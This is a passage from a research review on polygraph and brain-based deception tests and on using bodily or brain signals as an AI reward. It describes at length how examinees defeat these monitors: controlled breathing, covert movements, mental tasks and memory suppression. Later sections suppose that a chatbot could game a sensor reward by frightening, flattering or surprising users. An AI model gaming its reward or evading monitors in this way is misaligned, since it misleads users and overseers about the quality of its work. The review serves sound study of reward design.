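The experiments also differ in how much the examinees could learn beforehand. At one extreme, examinees know nothing about the test and try whatever occurs to them. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) combined four mock-crime experiments with 65 participants. About 60 percent of the guilty participants said they had tried something, usually relaxing or controlling their breathing. Their attempts made no difference to the results, and none of them passed. Relaxing throughout the test would fail because it makes both kinds of response smaller.

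Honts and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2001, with 192 participants, half of whom stole an envelope. Of the 96 guilty people, 86 tried at least one countermeasure, most often a mental one. Some told themselves that they hadn't really stolen the money because a researcher had told them to take it, and others imagined being somewhere else. The 86 scored slightly worse than the ten who tried nothing, though a comparison with only ten people could miss a modest benefit.

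Being good at producing emotions doesn't seem to help by itself. Dawson recruited actors trained in the Stanislavski method, who use personal memories to recreate emotions, and offered them five dollars to beat a comparison question test. None of the guilty actors passed. Honts notes that Dawson told the actors nothing about how the test worked, so they may well have produced their emotions at the wrong moments.

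*Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (Honts and Alloway, 2007) found that a book explaining the test and possible countermeasures had no significant effect on the test's accuracy. Honts and Alloway divided 40 people into two guilty and two innocent groups of ten, and gave one group of each kind a week with the book. They conclude that worries about readily available information "seem unfounded", which is rather strong for groups of ten. If the book had helped two or three of the ten guilty readers, the experiment could easily have missed it.

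In *The Effects of Information and Practice on the Accuracy of Physiological Detection* (1979), Louis Rovner, then a doctoral student of Raskin's, compared the effects of reading and practice in a single experiment. He recruited 72 men through a newspaper advertisement. Half took a ring from a cashbox in a secretary's desk, and the other half heard only a general description of the theft. Each man got $7.50 for taking part and could earn a $10 bonus by appearing innocent.

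Rovner then randomly assigned the men to three groups. The first waited 40 minutes with newspapers and magazines. The second spent the time with a booklet and a tape that explained the theory of the test, showed photographs of the responses examiners look for, and suggested ways to produce them. The third had the same material and then took two practice tests. After each test, they looked at their charts and talked with the experimenter about how well they had done.

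For the real test, a scorer who knew nothing about the men scored each pair of questions from −3 to +3 on each of four bodily measures. A total of +6 or more was a pass, and −6 or less was a fail.

| Preparation | Guilty men who passed | Innocent men who failed | Mean score, guilty | Mean score, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −12.6 | +18.1 |
| Information | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −10.9 | +15.2 |
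| Information and practice | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | −5.7 | +5.6 |

Of the 24 men who only read the booklet, 16 could tell the relevant questions from the comparison questions, compared with two of the 24 who had no preparation. But knowing when to respond wasn't enough for any of the guilty men to pass. Rovner therefore attributes the change in the third group to practice combined with feedback. Men in that group could use their charts to judge whether what they were doing had any effect.

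This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the results of three men. If practice made no difference and three of the 24 guilty men with information would have passed anyway, all three would have landed in the practice group by chance about 11 percent of the time. The differences between the three guilty groups' mean scores weren't statistically significant either.

It is also unclear how the three successful men passed. They reported controlled breathing, relaxation and making excuses to themselves, and one had deliberately lied in answer to the comparison questions. Another 22 guilty men in the experiment tried countermeasures and didn't pass, though many had used the same ones. In Rovner's questionnaire, 11 of the 12 guilty men who practised said they had tried something, which rules out Honts's suspicion that the three might have been the only men in that group who used any method.

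The results for the individual measures are consistent with what Honts found three years later. The guilty men's mean skin conductance score barely improved with practice, from −6.6 to −5.5. Most of the overall improvement came from pulse, blood pressure and breathing. Two short practice sessions may be enough to affect those measures but not skin conductance.

Biofeedback goes further, because the person watches a reading as it changes and tries to control it. In 1978, Corcoran, Lewis and Garver reported that people who had learned to suppress their skin responses in this way, or by self-hypnosis, were harder to detect. Rovner and Honts both think the experiment is too flawed to interpret. The participants lied about a playing card and had no incentive to succeed. More seriously, the researchers gave biofeedback to the people whom a first test had detected most easily, instead of assigning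 people to groups at random. Such extreme results are usually partly luck, so these people would probably have been harder to detect the second time even without training.

In an earlier study, by contrast, Lykken identified every participant with a concealed information test, even after teaching them about countermeasures. In 1960 he gave secretaries, medical students, psychologists and psychiatrists a 15-minute lecture about skin responses, the test and possible countermeasures. They practised producing responses while watching their results on the instrument, and he offered $10 to anyone who could defeat the scoring. Lykken didn't report what they did during the test, so some may not have used what they had learned.

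Apart from Lykken's result, the studies seem to show a dose-response relation, in which more learning brings more success. None of the guilty people in the 1988 experiments passed by improvising, and none of Rovner's passed after reading. A quarter of Rovner's passed after two practice tests, and about half of the volunteers coached by an expert passed. This only suggests such a relation, because only Rovner's experiment varied the amount of practice while keeping everything else the same. The studies also differed in their methods, examiners, scoring rules and rewards. The coached volunteers learned a particular technique for particular questions, while Rovner's men chose from a list, so the coached group may have done better because of what they learned rather than how long they practised.

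Lykken's participants failed to beat the polygraph despite getting feedback, as did nearly all of Honts's students despite individual coaching. A proper test of the effect of practice would teach everyone the same technique, randomly assign people to different numbers of practice sessions, and check each reading separately. It would show whether success keeps rising with practice or levels off.

### When innocent people try it

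Innocent people also have a reason to use countermeasures, since they know the test can fail them. None of the innocent participants in the 1988 experiments reported using any, but 44 of the 96 in the 2001 experiment did. Those 44 averaged −3.91 points, where negative scores point to deception, while the rest averaged +4.55. Honts and colleagues conclude that innocent people harm their chances by trying countermeasures. Honts and Alloway also found that people who reported using them looked less truthful.

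Neither result proves that the countermeasures caused the harm, because participants chose whether to use them. An innocent person who feels alarmed by the question about the theft may be more likely to try something, and would have scored badly anyway. In the 2001 experiment, participants also reported their countermeasures in the same debriefing where they learned their results, so someone who had just heard that they failed might have searched their memory harder for something they had done. Still, countermeasures could plausibly backfire. If an innocent person makes a special effort to stay calm during the relevant question, the effort may itself produce a response, which would count against them.

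Rovner's experiment gives better evidence of harm because it assigned practice at random. Practice lowered the innocent men's mean score from 18.1 to 5.6, just below the pass mark, a statistically significant drop. Countermeasures can't explain most of it, because only one of those 12 men said he had used any. Rovner had predicted that people who understood the comparison questions would worry about them less. But information alone lowered the mean by only about three points, so hearing similar questions in two practice tests may have reduced that worry more. Anything that makes the comparison questions routine therefore puts innocent people at risk of not passing.

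Innocent people face another danger if an examiner suspects them of using countermeasures. The National Research Council reports that several agencies may treat anyone who appears to use countermeasures as if they had failed the test. Innocent people do sometimes use them, as 44 participants did in the 2001 experiment. But in a 1999 court case, an examiner from the Ohio State Highway Patrol testified that people use countermeasures only to cover deception.

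### The Council's assessment

The National Research Council called countermeasures perhaps the most serious potential problem with using the polygraph in practice. It concluded that Honts and his colleagues had produced evidence that guilty people can become substantially harder to detect in both kinds of test after very little training. Physical methods generally seemed to work better than mental ones, and a combination probably works best. But the Council had several reservations about applying these results outside the laboratory.

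All the studies used mock crimes, and most used researchers or their assistants as examiners. The participants had little at stake. In the 2001 experiment, the bonus for passing was one dollar. A real spy has far more reason to prepare, but faces an experienced interrogator who may get a confession regardless of the polygraph results. The Council thought the laboratory results might understate or overstate the effect of countermeasures in real cases.

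Most of the evidence for large effects also came from one group of researchers, and the Council wanted other laboratories to confirm it with different methods. This seems right, because More couldn't reproduce Kubis's result and Ben-Shakhar and his colleagues found only weak effects. But Honts has no obvious motive to exaggerate these effects, since he has generally defended the comparison question test.

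The Council also complained that researchers usually trained people in a method and then looked only at the verdict. They rarely checked whether biting the tongue, for instance, increased the responses to comparison questions, and whether that increase changed the result. Without both checks, nobody can say why a method worked or failed. The early experiments by Rovner and Honts did report each measure separately. In both, guilty people's pulse readings moved in the direction that indicates innocence while their skin responses hardly did, which the verdicts alone would not have shown.

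The most important gap in the published research is the lack of studies on highly motivated people who have trained for a long time. The Council found none, though it allowed that classified studies might exist. It expected foreign intelligence services to look for ways to get their agents through the test, and thought that a lot of time and effort might produce countermeasures that are very hard to detect. It could not tell from the published research whether such training would be likely to work or how long it would take.

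## Can countermeasures be detected, and does measuring the brain help?

Examiners may sometimes detect physical countermeasures, such as moving a muscle, but there is no good evidence that they can detect purely mental ones. Measuring the brain doesn't remove the problem, because in several experiments people with very little training made brain-based tests much less accurate. Some brain responses were less affected than others by the few countermeasures researchers have tried.

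### What examiners and sensors can spot

Polygraph examiners commonly say they can recognise countermeasures by watching the examinee and studying the chart. The National Research Council found little to support this. A 1987 experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher suggested that detection was possible, but five other reports by Honts and colleagues, from 1983 to 2001, suggest that examiners are bad at it. Most of this evidence comes from the same mock-crime experiments that showed countermeasures working, so it has the same weaknesses. The Council found no research on whether training would improve detection.

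Some countermeasures should be easier to notice than others. The Council expected sedatives such as diazepam to change a person's behavior noticeably, although the examiner in the 1981 meprobamate experiment noticed nothing. Some polygraph equipment reportedly includes motion sensors to detect tensed muscles. Raskin and Kircher presented some evidence in 1990 that such sensors can detect particular movements, but their study was a small pilot, and the Council called the sensors' general value a matter for conjecture.

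Motion sensors can't detect mental countermeasures, such as counting backwards by sevens. The Council found no evidence that examiners can detect them, and Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, was no more hopeful nine years later.

The Council thought that pain, muscle tension and exciting thoughts very probably each produce their own pattern of bodily changes, perhaps including changes that a polygraph doesn't record. If so, researchers might learn to tell these patterns from one another and from the signs of deception. But nobody seemed to have looked for them, and the Council thought examiners' claims would be much more credible if somebody had.

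Even a perfect detector of countermeasures would not detect guilt, because some innocent people use countermeasures too. In the Council's hypothetical agency, ten of the 10,000 employees are spies. If all ten used countermeasures, along with 5 percent of the loyal staff who feared failing by mistake, the detector would flag about 510 people, 500 of them loyal. The Council pointed out that agencies will face this problem whenever spies are rare, and that the number of loyal people using countermeasures may be growing as claims of their effectiveness spread.

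### Brain waves and the P300

Examiners who can't detect a countermeasure could instead use a measurement that countermeasures don't affect, and many people have hoped that the brain would provide one. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, attribute part of the appeal of brain-based tests to an assumption that brain activity is more automatic than sweating or heart rate, and harder to fake. Donoso's case for rewarding AI systems with brain signals relies on a similar idea. In 2008, an Indian court relied partly on an EEG test to convict a woman of killing her fiancé. During the test, she sat silently in an electrode cap and listened to statements about the murder.

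Most EEG tests of this kind are concealed information tests that compare the P300 response to a crime item with the response to neutral items. They also include a "target" item that the examiner tells examinees to look out for, which shows whether they are paying attention. EEG is so noisy that the examiner usually has to present the items several hundred times and average the responses. Published accuracy often exceeds 90 percent.

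In 2004, Peter Rosenfeld of Northwestern University and three colleagues showed that adding responses works against P300 tests as well as the polygraph. Their examinees secretly responded to neutral items, for example with a slight movement. This gave the neutral items a meaning, so they produced larger P300s and the crime item stood out less. The secret tasks may also have drawn attention away from the crime item and made its P300 smaller. In later studies, people silently said their own names instead, which an observer would almost certainly not notice.

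Rosenfeld's laboratory published a redesigned test, the Complex Trial Protocol, in 2008. In the old test, examinees had to recognise an item and decide whether it was the target at the same moment, and the two jobs competed for attention. In the new test, the examinee first sees a crime item or a neutral item and presses a button that means only "I saw it", then makes the decision about a target afterwards. With less competition for attention, the crime item produces a larger P300. Response times also gave a clue to countermeasures, because people who first performed a secret task took longer to press the button.

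Researchers then trained examinees to perform the secret task and press the button at the same time, and the delay disappeared. But the P300 still identified more than 80 percent of the guilty people who had learned this strategy, compared with over 90 percent usually. The delay was therefore much easier to remove than the P300 response. Murphy and Rissman judge that countermeasures have only a modest effect on a well-designed version of this test, and that perhaps only highly trained people can use them.

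That judgement depends heavily on one laboratory, much as the polygraph evidence depends on Honts. Rosenfeld's group developed the protocol and has produced most of the published research on EEG memory detection. The first independent study of the protocol appeared in 2016, and its title includes the phrases "corroboration of previous findings" and "highlights on vulnerabilities".

All these methods work by adding responses to the neutral items. Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013) found in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests* that people can instead reduce the response to the crime item by keeping the memory out of mind. They describe their study as the first to challenge the assumption that a reminder of a crime automatically produces memory-related brain activity. A second paper reported a similar result in 2015. Suppression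 may not work for something as familiar as one's own name, and a different task might prevent it.

This finding counts against the argument that involuntary signals are honest. People can influence their P300 by choosing what to think about, even though they can't directly choose to make it smaller.

### Brain scanners

fMRI can measure activity in deep brain structures that EEG can't reach, so it might detect something an examinee can't disguise. But the early findings were not very consistent, even when every participant cooperated. Ben-Shakhar noted that studies with similar procedures did not fully reproduce each other's results.

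*Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) was the first study to test countermeasures in a brain scanner. Participants tried to hide that they recognised their own date of birth among other dates. Without countermeasures, activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, revealed the concealed knowledge in every participant. After they learned to respond to some of the other dates with finger and toe movements too small to see, accuracy fell to 33 percent.

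The movements left the kind of signature the Council had predicted. No observer could see them, but they involved the part of the brain that controls movement, and the researchers could detect them there. An examinee's obvious next step would be to use a countermeasure that involves no movement.

Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, tried this with 20 students in Padua. Each student had a secret digit between 3 and 8 and believed that an experimenter in another room was trying to identify it from the scans. As a countermeasure, the students concentrated on superficial features of the secret digit, such as its font, and recalled personal memories for the neutral digits. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers analysed brain regions chosen from the earlier experiment, but the drop wasn't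 significant when they analysed the whole brain. The researchers suggest that whole-brain analysis may be more robust, but its accuracy was fairly low to start with, which left less room for a drop.

*Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) reports the most informative scanning experiment. The researchers showed 24 men 200 photographs of faces. The next day, the men saw the same faces in a scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. For the first half of the session, they truthfully pressed a button for "old" or "new". The researchers used these trials to train a decoder, a program that learns which patterns of brain activity go with recognition and which with novelty.

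In the second half, the men tried to fool the decoder. They pressed the opposite button, and when they recognised a face, they focused on the lighting and edges in the photograph. When a face was new, they thought of someone they knew who looked similar. They got these instructions only after the truthful half, when they were already in the scanner.

The decoder had an accuracy index of 0.67 on truthful trials that it hadn't seen in training, but only 0.51 on the concealment trials, which is no better than chance. Both figures are for single faces, so they aren't comparable with polygraph figures, which combine many responses into one verdict about a person. Considering only the tenth of trials on which the decoder was most confident didn't help. It was right on 73 percent of these when the men were truthful and on 52 percent when they weren't.

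The timing suggests how the concealment worked. The men had to recognise a face before they could know which strategy to use, and between four and six seconds after it appeared, the decoder still did slightly better than chance, at 0.55. The researchers then applied a decoder trained on that early period in the truthful trials to brain activity about four seconds later in the concealment trials. It scored 0.43, so it was wrong more often than right. By then, thinking of a lookalike had made the brain activity for a new face resemble that for a remembered one. At the early stage, men with stronger memories had more difficulty hiding them from the decoder, which suggests that concealment is harder when the memory is vivid.

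Uncapher and colleagues also trained a new decoder on some of the concealment trials and tested it on the rest. Its index was 0.78, higher than the original decoder's with truthful men, probably because old and new faces now prompted two very different mental tasks, which were easier to tell apart than the memories. The new decoder failed on the truthful trials, with an index of 0.52.

So concealment can be easy to detect with examples of it. Uncapher and colleagues had examples because they knew which faces each man had studied and had chosen the concealment strategy themselves. An examiner doesn't know what an uncooperative suspect remembers or how the suspect is hiding it. A designer with an approval decoder would have the same problem if a policy began to produce unfamiliar reactions.

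A decoder can fail even when people aren't trying to defeat it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants rated the attractiveness of old and new faces instead of saying whether they recognised them, and decoding accuracy fell to chance or close to it.

Measuring the brain also doesn't solve the problem of specificity, because a scanner doesn't show where knowledge came from. Murphy and Rissman describe a 2015 experiment in which one group carried out a mock theft, another only planned it, and a third learned about half of the details in a neutral setting. A decoder could detect whether people knew the details, but it couldn't reliably distinguish those who had carried out the mock theft from the other two groups.

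### A response that held up

In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied a design that measures brain responses at two moments. They randomly assigned 90 people to three groups of 30. Two groups stole a ring from a drawer, and the third walked around the same room without taking anything. Everyone then saw the words for the ring, four other pieces of jewellery and a wallet, which served as the target, and denied recognising any of the jewellery. After each answer, the screen showed either "+4", which supposedly meant that the machine had judged the answer truthful, or "−2", which supposedly meant that it had detected a lie.

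The feedback on the jewellery was fake and random, but the thieves didn't know that, and they had a reason to care about the verdict on the ring in particular. The researchers therefore measured two brain waves that followed the feedback, as well as the P300 to each word, which reflects recognition. The feedback-related negativity peaked about a quarter of a second after the feedback, and the feedback P300 peaked about 0.2 seconds after that. One group of thieves also used a countermeasure, silently imagining their first name after one neutral word and their last name after another.

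| Brain response | Accuracy index without countermeasures | Accuracy index with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| P300 to the word | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Feedback-related negativity | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| P300 to the feedback | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average of all three | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The countermeasure weakened the response to the words, as it had in older tests, but the feedback P300 still separated the thieves from the innocent people well. Zheng and colleagues had predicted this because they theorized that the feedback waves depend on how much a person wants to conceal something, not on how noticeable the item is.

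These results need some caution because each group had 29 people after exclusions, and a Bayesian analysis gave only weak support both for the countermeasure's effect on the word P300 and for its lack of effect on the feedback P300. A more important limitation is that the thieves were taught to make neutral words meaningful but not to change their response to the feedback, for example by imagining their names when a verdict appeared after a neutral word. The experiment shows that a countermeasure aimed at one response can leave another intact, but it didn't test whether people could change the second response if they tried.

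The last row of the table also shows a risk of combining measures. When nobody used countermeasures, averaging the three responses with equal weight gave the best result or tied for best. With countermeasures, the average did worse than the feedback P300 alone because it included a response that the thieves had altered. An examiner who didn't know which response had been altered would still have done better with the average than with the word P300 alone. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so a larger study might rank the measures differently.

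### How long a new measure helps

The history of the P300 tests suggests that a new measure helps until people learn to influence it. Slow reaction times exposed countermeasures until researchers taught people to avoid the delay. Brain scans detected every concealed birth date until participants learned to make a few tiny movements. The losses ranged from perhaps a tenth of the Complex Trial Protocol's hits to all of the decoder's accuracy in the face experiment. Among older bodily measures, Ben-Shakhar reports that mental countermeasures weaken detection by skin conductance but not by breathing. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a test using eye movements also resisted countermeasures.

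These experiments can't show whether the more robust measures would stay robust under further testing. Most had no more than a few dozen participants per group and tested one strategy, usually one the researchers had invented with a particular measure in mind. They do show convincingly that people can deliberately influence some brain readings, since one successful strategy is enough to establish that. A failed strategy is much weaker evidence of resistance, because a different one might succeed.

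The participants also had little chance to improve. The men in the face experiment and the students in Padua never saw how their efforts changed the readings, unlike the men who practised in Rovner's polygraph experiment. Zheng's thieves received random feedback about the jewellery, so they couldn't learn from it. A signal that still worked when untrained participants tried a single strategy in the laboratory has therefore not yet been tested under anything like the pressure of reinforcement learning.

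## Can someone else produce the bodily response without earning approval?

Yes, often with very little effort. A polygraph examinee alters their own bodily responses, while an AI system has to alter another person's. Polygraph examiners also do this when their questions make innocent people sweat. In Zheng's experiment with the stolen ring, even random verdicts produced the brain waves that follow feedback.

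To raise a reading without earning approval, a system only needs another cause of the same response. Each signal below has several.

| Signal | What approval should do to it | What else does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Raise it | Fear, disgust, anything new or sudden, having to press a key |
| Heart rate | Raise it | Anger, fear, sadness, climbing stairs |
| Cheek muscle | Tense it into a smile | Politeness, submission, an audience |
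| Brow muscle | Relax it | An easy task, or giving up on a hard one |
| P300 | Make it larger | Rare, surprising or personally meaningful items |
| Error-related potential | Prevent it | Errors that the observer expects or doesn't notice |

### Novelty, surprise and small demands

Anything new or significant triggers the orienting response that a concealed information test detects in a burglar. A sudden loud noise also makes people startle. Both responses raise skin conductance, whether or not the person approves of the event. People get used to a repeated stimulus, so a system that relied on novelty would have to keep varying what it did, which a chatbot can do easily.

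Giving the observer a small task also increases the bodily response. *An improved algorithm for model-based analysis of evoked skin conductance responses* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 volunteers pressed a key after each picture to indicate whether they liked it. The researchers included the key press because it increases the skin's response. A chatbot that ended its answers by asking the user to click something might get the same increase without improving the answers.

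Text on a screen can be enough to produce the bodily response. Patel, Dixit and Bhagat (2025), in *Autonomic arousal to emojis*, measured skin conductance in 100 people who saw emojis together with emotional words. Skin conductance was higher than in a neutral condition whether the emoji matched or contradicted the word.

A stimulus can evoke a large P300 without being welcome. Examinees produced one by silently saying their own names, so a chatbot might evoke one by occasionally using the user's name. Error-related potentials have a different weakness, because a system would earn reward for not evoking them. An observer who has watched a robot drop ten cups will probably expect it to drop the eleventh, so the error-related potential may shrink even though the robot is as clumsy as before.

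### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures

Peter Lang, Margaret Bradley and their colleagues at the University of Florida studied emotional responses by showing volunteers photographs one at a time while sensors recorded their bodily responses. The volunteers also rated each picture for pleasantness and for arousal, meaning how calm or stirred up it made them feel. Skin conductance rises with arousal, whether the picture is pleasant or unpleasant. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis that summarises this research, pupil size also tracks arousal, while heart rate, facial muscles and the startle reflex depend more on pleasantness.

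Researchers can separate the two dimensions because Lang's group published a large set of pictures with average ratings. *Facial thermal variations* used 20 pleasant pictures with a mean pleasantness of 7.33 on a nine-point scale and 20 unpleasant ones with a mean of 2.27. The two sets had similar mean arousal, at 5.43 and 5.77, while 20 neutral pictures averaged 2.91. In the similar set used in *Read My Face*, the pleasant pictures include babies and erotic couples, the unpleasant ones include attacks and mutilations, and the neutral ones include household objects.

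A system that chose from these pictures to raise skin conductance would gain little by showing babies instead of mutilations, but it would avoid the household objects. This bias against unexciting material matters more for a chatbot, because sound advice about a sore knee probably excites people about as little as a picture of a household object does.

Heart rate does somewhat better. *Interoceptive signals and emotional states shape temporal perception through heart rate modulation* found that people's hearts beat more slowly during unpleasant videos than during neutral or pleasant ones. But heart rate didn't differ between the neutral and pleasant videos, so it might show when someone disliked an answer but not when they liked one.

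People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are looking at an unpleasant picture than at a neutral one, and less hard when the picture is pleasant. But a designer who wanted to use this startle reflex would have to keep startling the observer.

### Does each emotion have its own pattern?

A combination of readings might succeed where single readings fail. If every emotion had a distinctive pattern across the heart, lungs and skin, software could learn to reward the pattern for happiness and ignore the one for disgust. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by combining the results of about 200 laboratory studies, which had 8,443 participants in total. Researchers in those studies had tried to make people angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, or had given them something neutral, and compared their readings with a baseline.

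Siegel and colleagues had enough data to assess 35 combinations of an emotional condition and a bodily measure, such as fear and heart rate. The average reading changed significantly in 22 of them, so emotions do affect the body. But different emotions often had the same effect. Skin conductance responses increased by 0.50 standard deviations in happiness and by 0.48 in disgust. Heart rate rose in happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Even neutral material raised systolic blood pressure, by 0.32 standard deviations.

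Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. In 16 of the 35 combinations, at least 30 percent of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The method used to produce the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of this variation.

The individual estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.12 to 0.89 for skin conductance responses in happiness and 0.16 to 0.82 in disgust, so the two emotions could really differ. Researchers may also have published positive results more readily. When Siegel and colleagues assumed that this bias was severe, the average effect of happiness across all measures fell from 0.32 to 0.18. Still, if the two skin conductance figures are about right, an investigator can learn almost nothing from a rise in skin conductance about which of the two emotions caused it, and the six in the earlier Bayes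 calculation would become roughly one.

Some researchers do find distinct bodily patterns for different emotions. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that the evidence for such patterns was strong. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises her results for anger, which raised heart rate and diastolic blood pressure in most studies. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig went by the most common result without giving larger studies more weight. The anger results also show only how consistently anger produces these changes, but a designer needs to know whether other states produce them too.

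Several groups have trained software to tell emotions apart using a combination of bodily readings, and it worked within their own experiments. But two groups that used the same music and films found different patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports that, among healthy older adults, some patterns of bodily activity were more common during film clips meant to produce certain emotions. Everyone watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to this result.

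This kind of software could be useful with the material it was trained on, but approval is narrower than happiness. A designer would need software that could distinguish pleasure at a good answer from pleasure at a compliment, and these experiments only tested whether software could distinguish one emotion from another.

### What a smile shows

Facial muscles are more promising because they respond to pleasantness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines how often people make the face that supposedly goes with an emotion, such as a scowl with anger. It cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion.

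The absence of a smile is therefore weak evidence of displeasure. It's harder to judge how strongly a smile indicates pleasure, because most studies don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies that looked for Duchenne smiles, which wrinkle the corners of the eyes and have a reputation for being genuine, in judo fighters who had just won a match. In one study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all during a social interaction. In the other, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smiles better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

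Frowns are ambiguous too. People also frown when they are confused or concentrating, so a chatbot might get less reward for an explanation that is correct but difficult.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements aren't reliable or specific enough to infer what a person feels. But in a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and others note that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful, even if they don't match six basic emotions one to one. They propose measuring the voice, head and body as well.

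The most favourable results come from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched a total of 2,185 evocative videos. Their average facial reactions to a video predicted, with "remarkable accuracy", the average feelings they reported, though individuals varied greatly. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* also offers some support, since happiness was one of only three kinds of emotion, out of 13, that actors portrayed with moderately reliable and specific facial movements.

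These findings are compatible, because an average over many faces can be informative even when a single face is not. A reward model trained on thousands of faces could probably predict how much people in general enjoy ordinary videos, but it would be less useful for judging one user's reaction. People also smile to be polite, a problem that bodily readings were meant to avoid.

### Can the response change the judgement?

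In the examples so far, the reading changes even if the observer's opinion doesn't. Some psychologists argue that people work out what they feel partly by noticing their own bodies. If so, producing the response in an observer could also change their opinion.

Stuart Valins tested a version of this in the 1960s by showing men pictures of semi-nude women while playing recordings that were supposedly the men's own heartbeats. According to *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, the men reported the most lust when the heartbeat seemed to speed up, less when it seemed to slow down, and least in the remaining condition. Botto and colleagues later found the same order, while Stern and colleagues got the highest ratings with the faster heartbeat but the lowest with the slower one. Both later studies therefore found the same effect of an apparently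 faster heartbeat, which didn't require any change in the men's real heart rate.

*Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, a more recent experiment, gave people false feedback through touch. The feedback affected their ratings of how intense emotional material was, and the effect emerged over 20-second blocks. A device that reported people's readings to them might therefore influence what they thought of an answer, particularly if it exaggerated those readings.

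The best-known experiment used real fear. In *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, Dutton and Aron (1974) had an attractive woman approach men on one of two bridges near Vancouver. One was a narrow, swaying suspension bridge 230 feet above rocks and rapids, and the other was a solid wooden bridge ten feet above a stream. She asked each man to write a short story about a picture, then offered her phone number in case he wanted to hear more about the study. Of the men who took the number, 9 of 18 from the suspension bridge called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low bridge. The men on the suspension bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content. When the interviewer was a man, the bridge made no significant difference.

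Thrill-seekers may prefer high bridges and may also be quicker to phone a stranger. Dutton and Aron therefore ran a second study using only visitors to the suspension bridge. A woman approached some men on the bridge and others at least ten minutes after they had crossed. Of the 20 men who took her number on the bridge, 13 phoned. Dutton and Aron report that 7 of 23 phoned among those approached later, but only 19 of those 23 had taken her number. Counting only the men who took it gives 7 of 19, and the difference in phone calls is then no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference in the stories doesn't have this problem.

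In a third experiment, conducted in a laboratory, 80 male students expected either a painful electric shock or a mild tingle. Those expecting pain rated their desire to date and kiss a woman taking part with them at 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 for those expecting a tingle. Dutton and Aron thought the men might have mistaken fear for attraction, but allowed that fear might have made them less inhibited about an attraction they already felt.

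Later work has cast doubt on these results. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Kenrick and colleagues in 1979. None of its four studies found that frightening circumstances increased attraction. Katarzyna Szczucka, who reanalysed the original results, argues that they don't support the conclusion that strong arousal is enough to increase attraction.

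The bridge study is therefore weak evidence that a system could win approval by frightening people. Experiments with false feedback have a better record, but they measured lust and emotional intensity. Someone judging advice about a knee can also think about whether the advice makes sense, so their heartbeat may sway them less.

### Three ways to raise the reading

Suppose three different answers raise the skin conductance of the user with the sore knee by the same amount.

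| What the chatbot does | User's opinion of the answer | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that knee pain can be a sign of bone cancer | No better | No better |
| Frightens the user, then offers reassurance and a compliment | Better | No better |
| Suggests an exercise that eases the pain | Better | Better |

The designer wants only the exercise, but the sensor gives all three answers the same score. Asking users what they think would expose the remark about cancer, which raises the reading but not their opinion, but would miss the reassurance, because users sincerely like it. Donoso's combination of ratings and a brain term has the same limitation. The ratings would count against the remark about cancer, but a reassuring answer could raise both terms, and the brain term would then increase the error.

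Polygraph research has no equivalent of the reassuring answer, because a countermeasure can change the chart but not whether the examinee stole the ring. Researchers who assigned the roles can therefore always count the test's mistakes. Approval, however, can be changed by the system under evaluation, so a designer who checks a sensor against users' stated opinions may find perfect agreement on answers that do nothing for the knee. Finding those answers takes evidence from outside the user's reaction, such as a doctor's assessment or whether the knee still hurts a month later.

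## Does a stronger bodily response to an advertisement mean that people will buy?

It depends on which bodily response is measured. In several experiments, activity in a reward region of the brain predicted how well advertisements, crowdfunding appeals and online videos did with the public, sometimes better than questionnaires did. Skin conductance and heart rate have been weaker predictors. But these experiments measured responses to existing material, whereas training changes the material to increase the measured response. There seem to be no published controlled tests of whether an advertisement changed in this way sells more.

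Neuromarketing uses recordings of the body and brain to study how people respond to advertising. It provides useful evidence here because companies can check those recordings against sales, which they count separately. A user's opinion of an AI's answer is a weaker check, since a flattering answer about a sore knee can raise both the opinion and the bodily reading. However, sales only show whether an advertisement persuaded people, not whether the purchase did them any good.

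### What the vendors sell, and whether they agree

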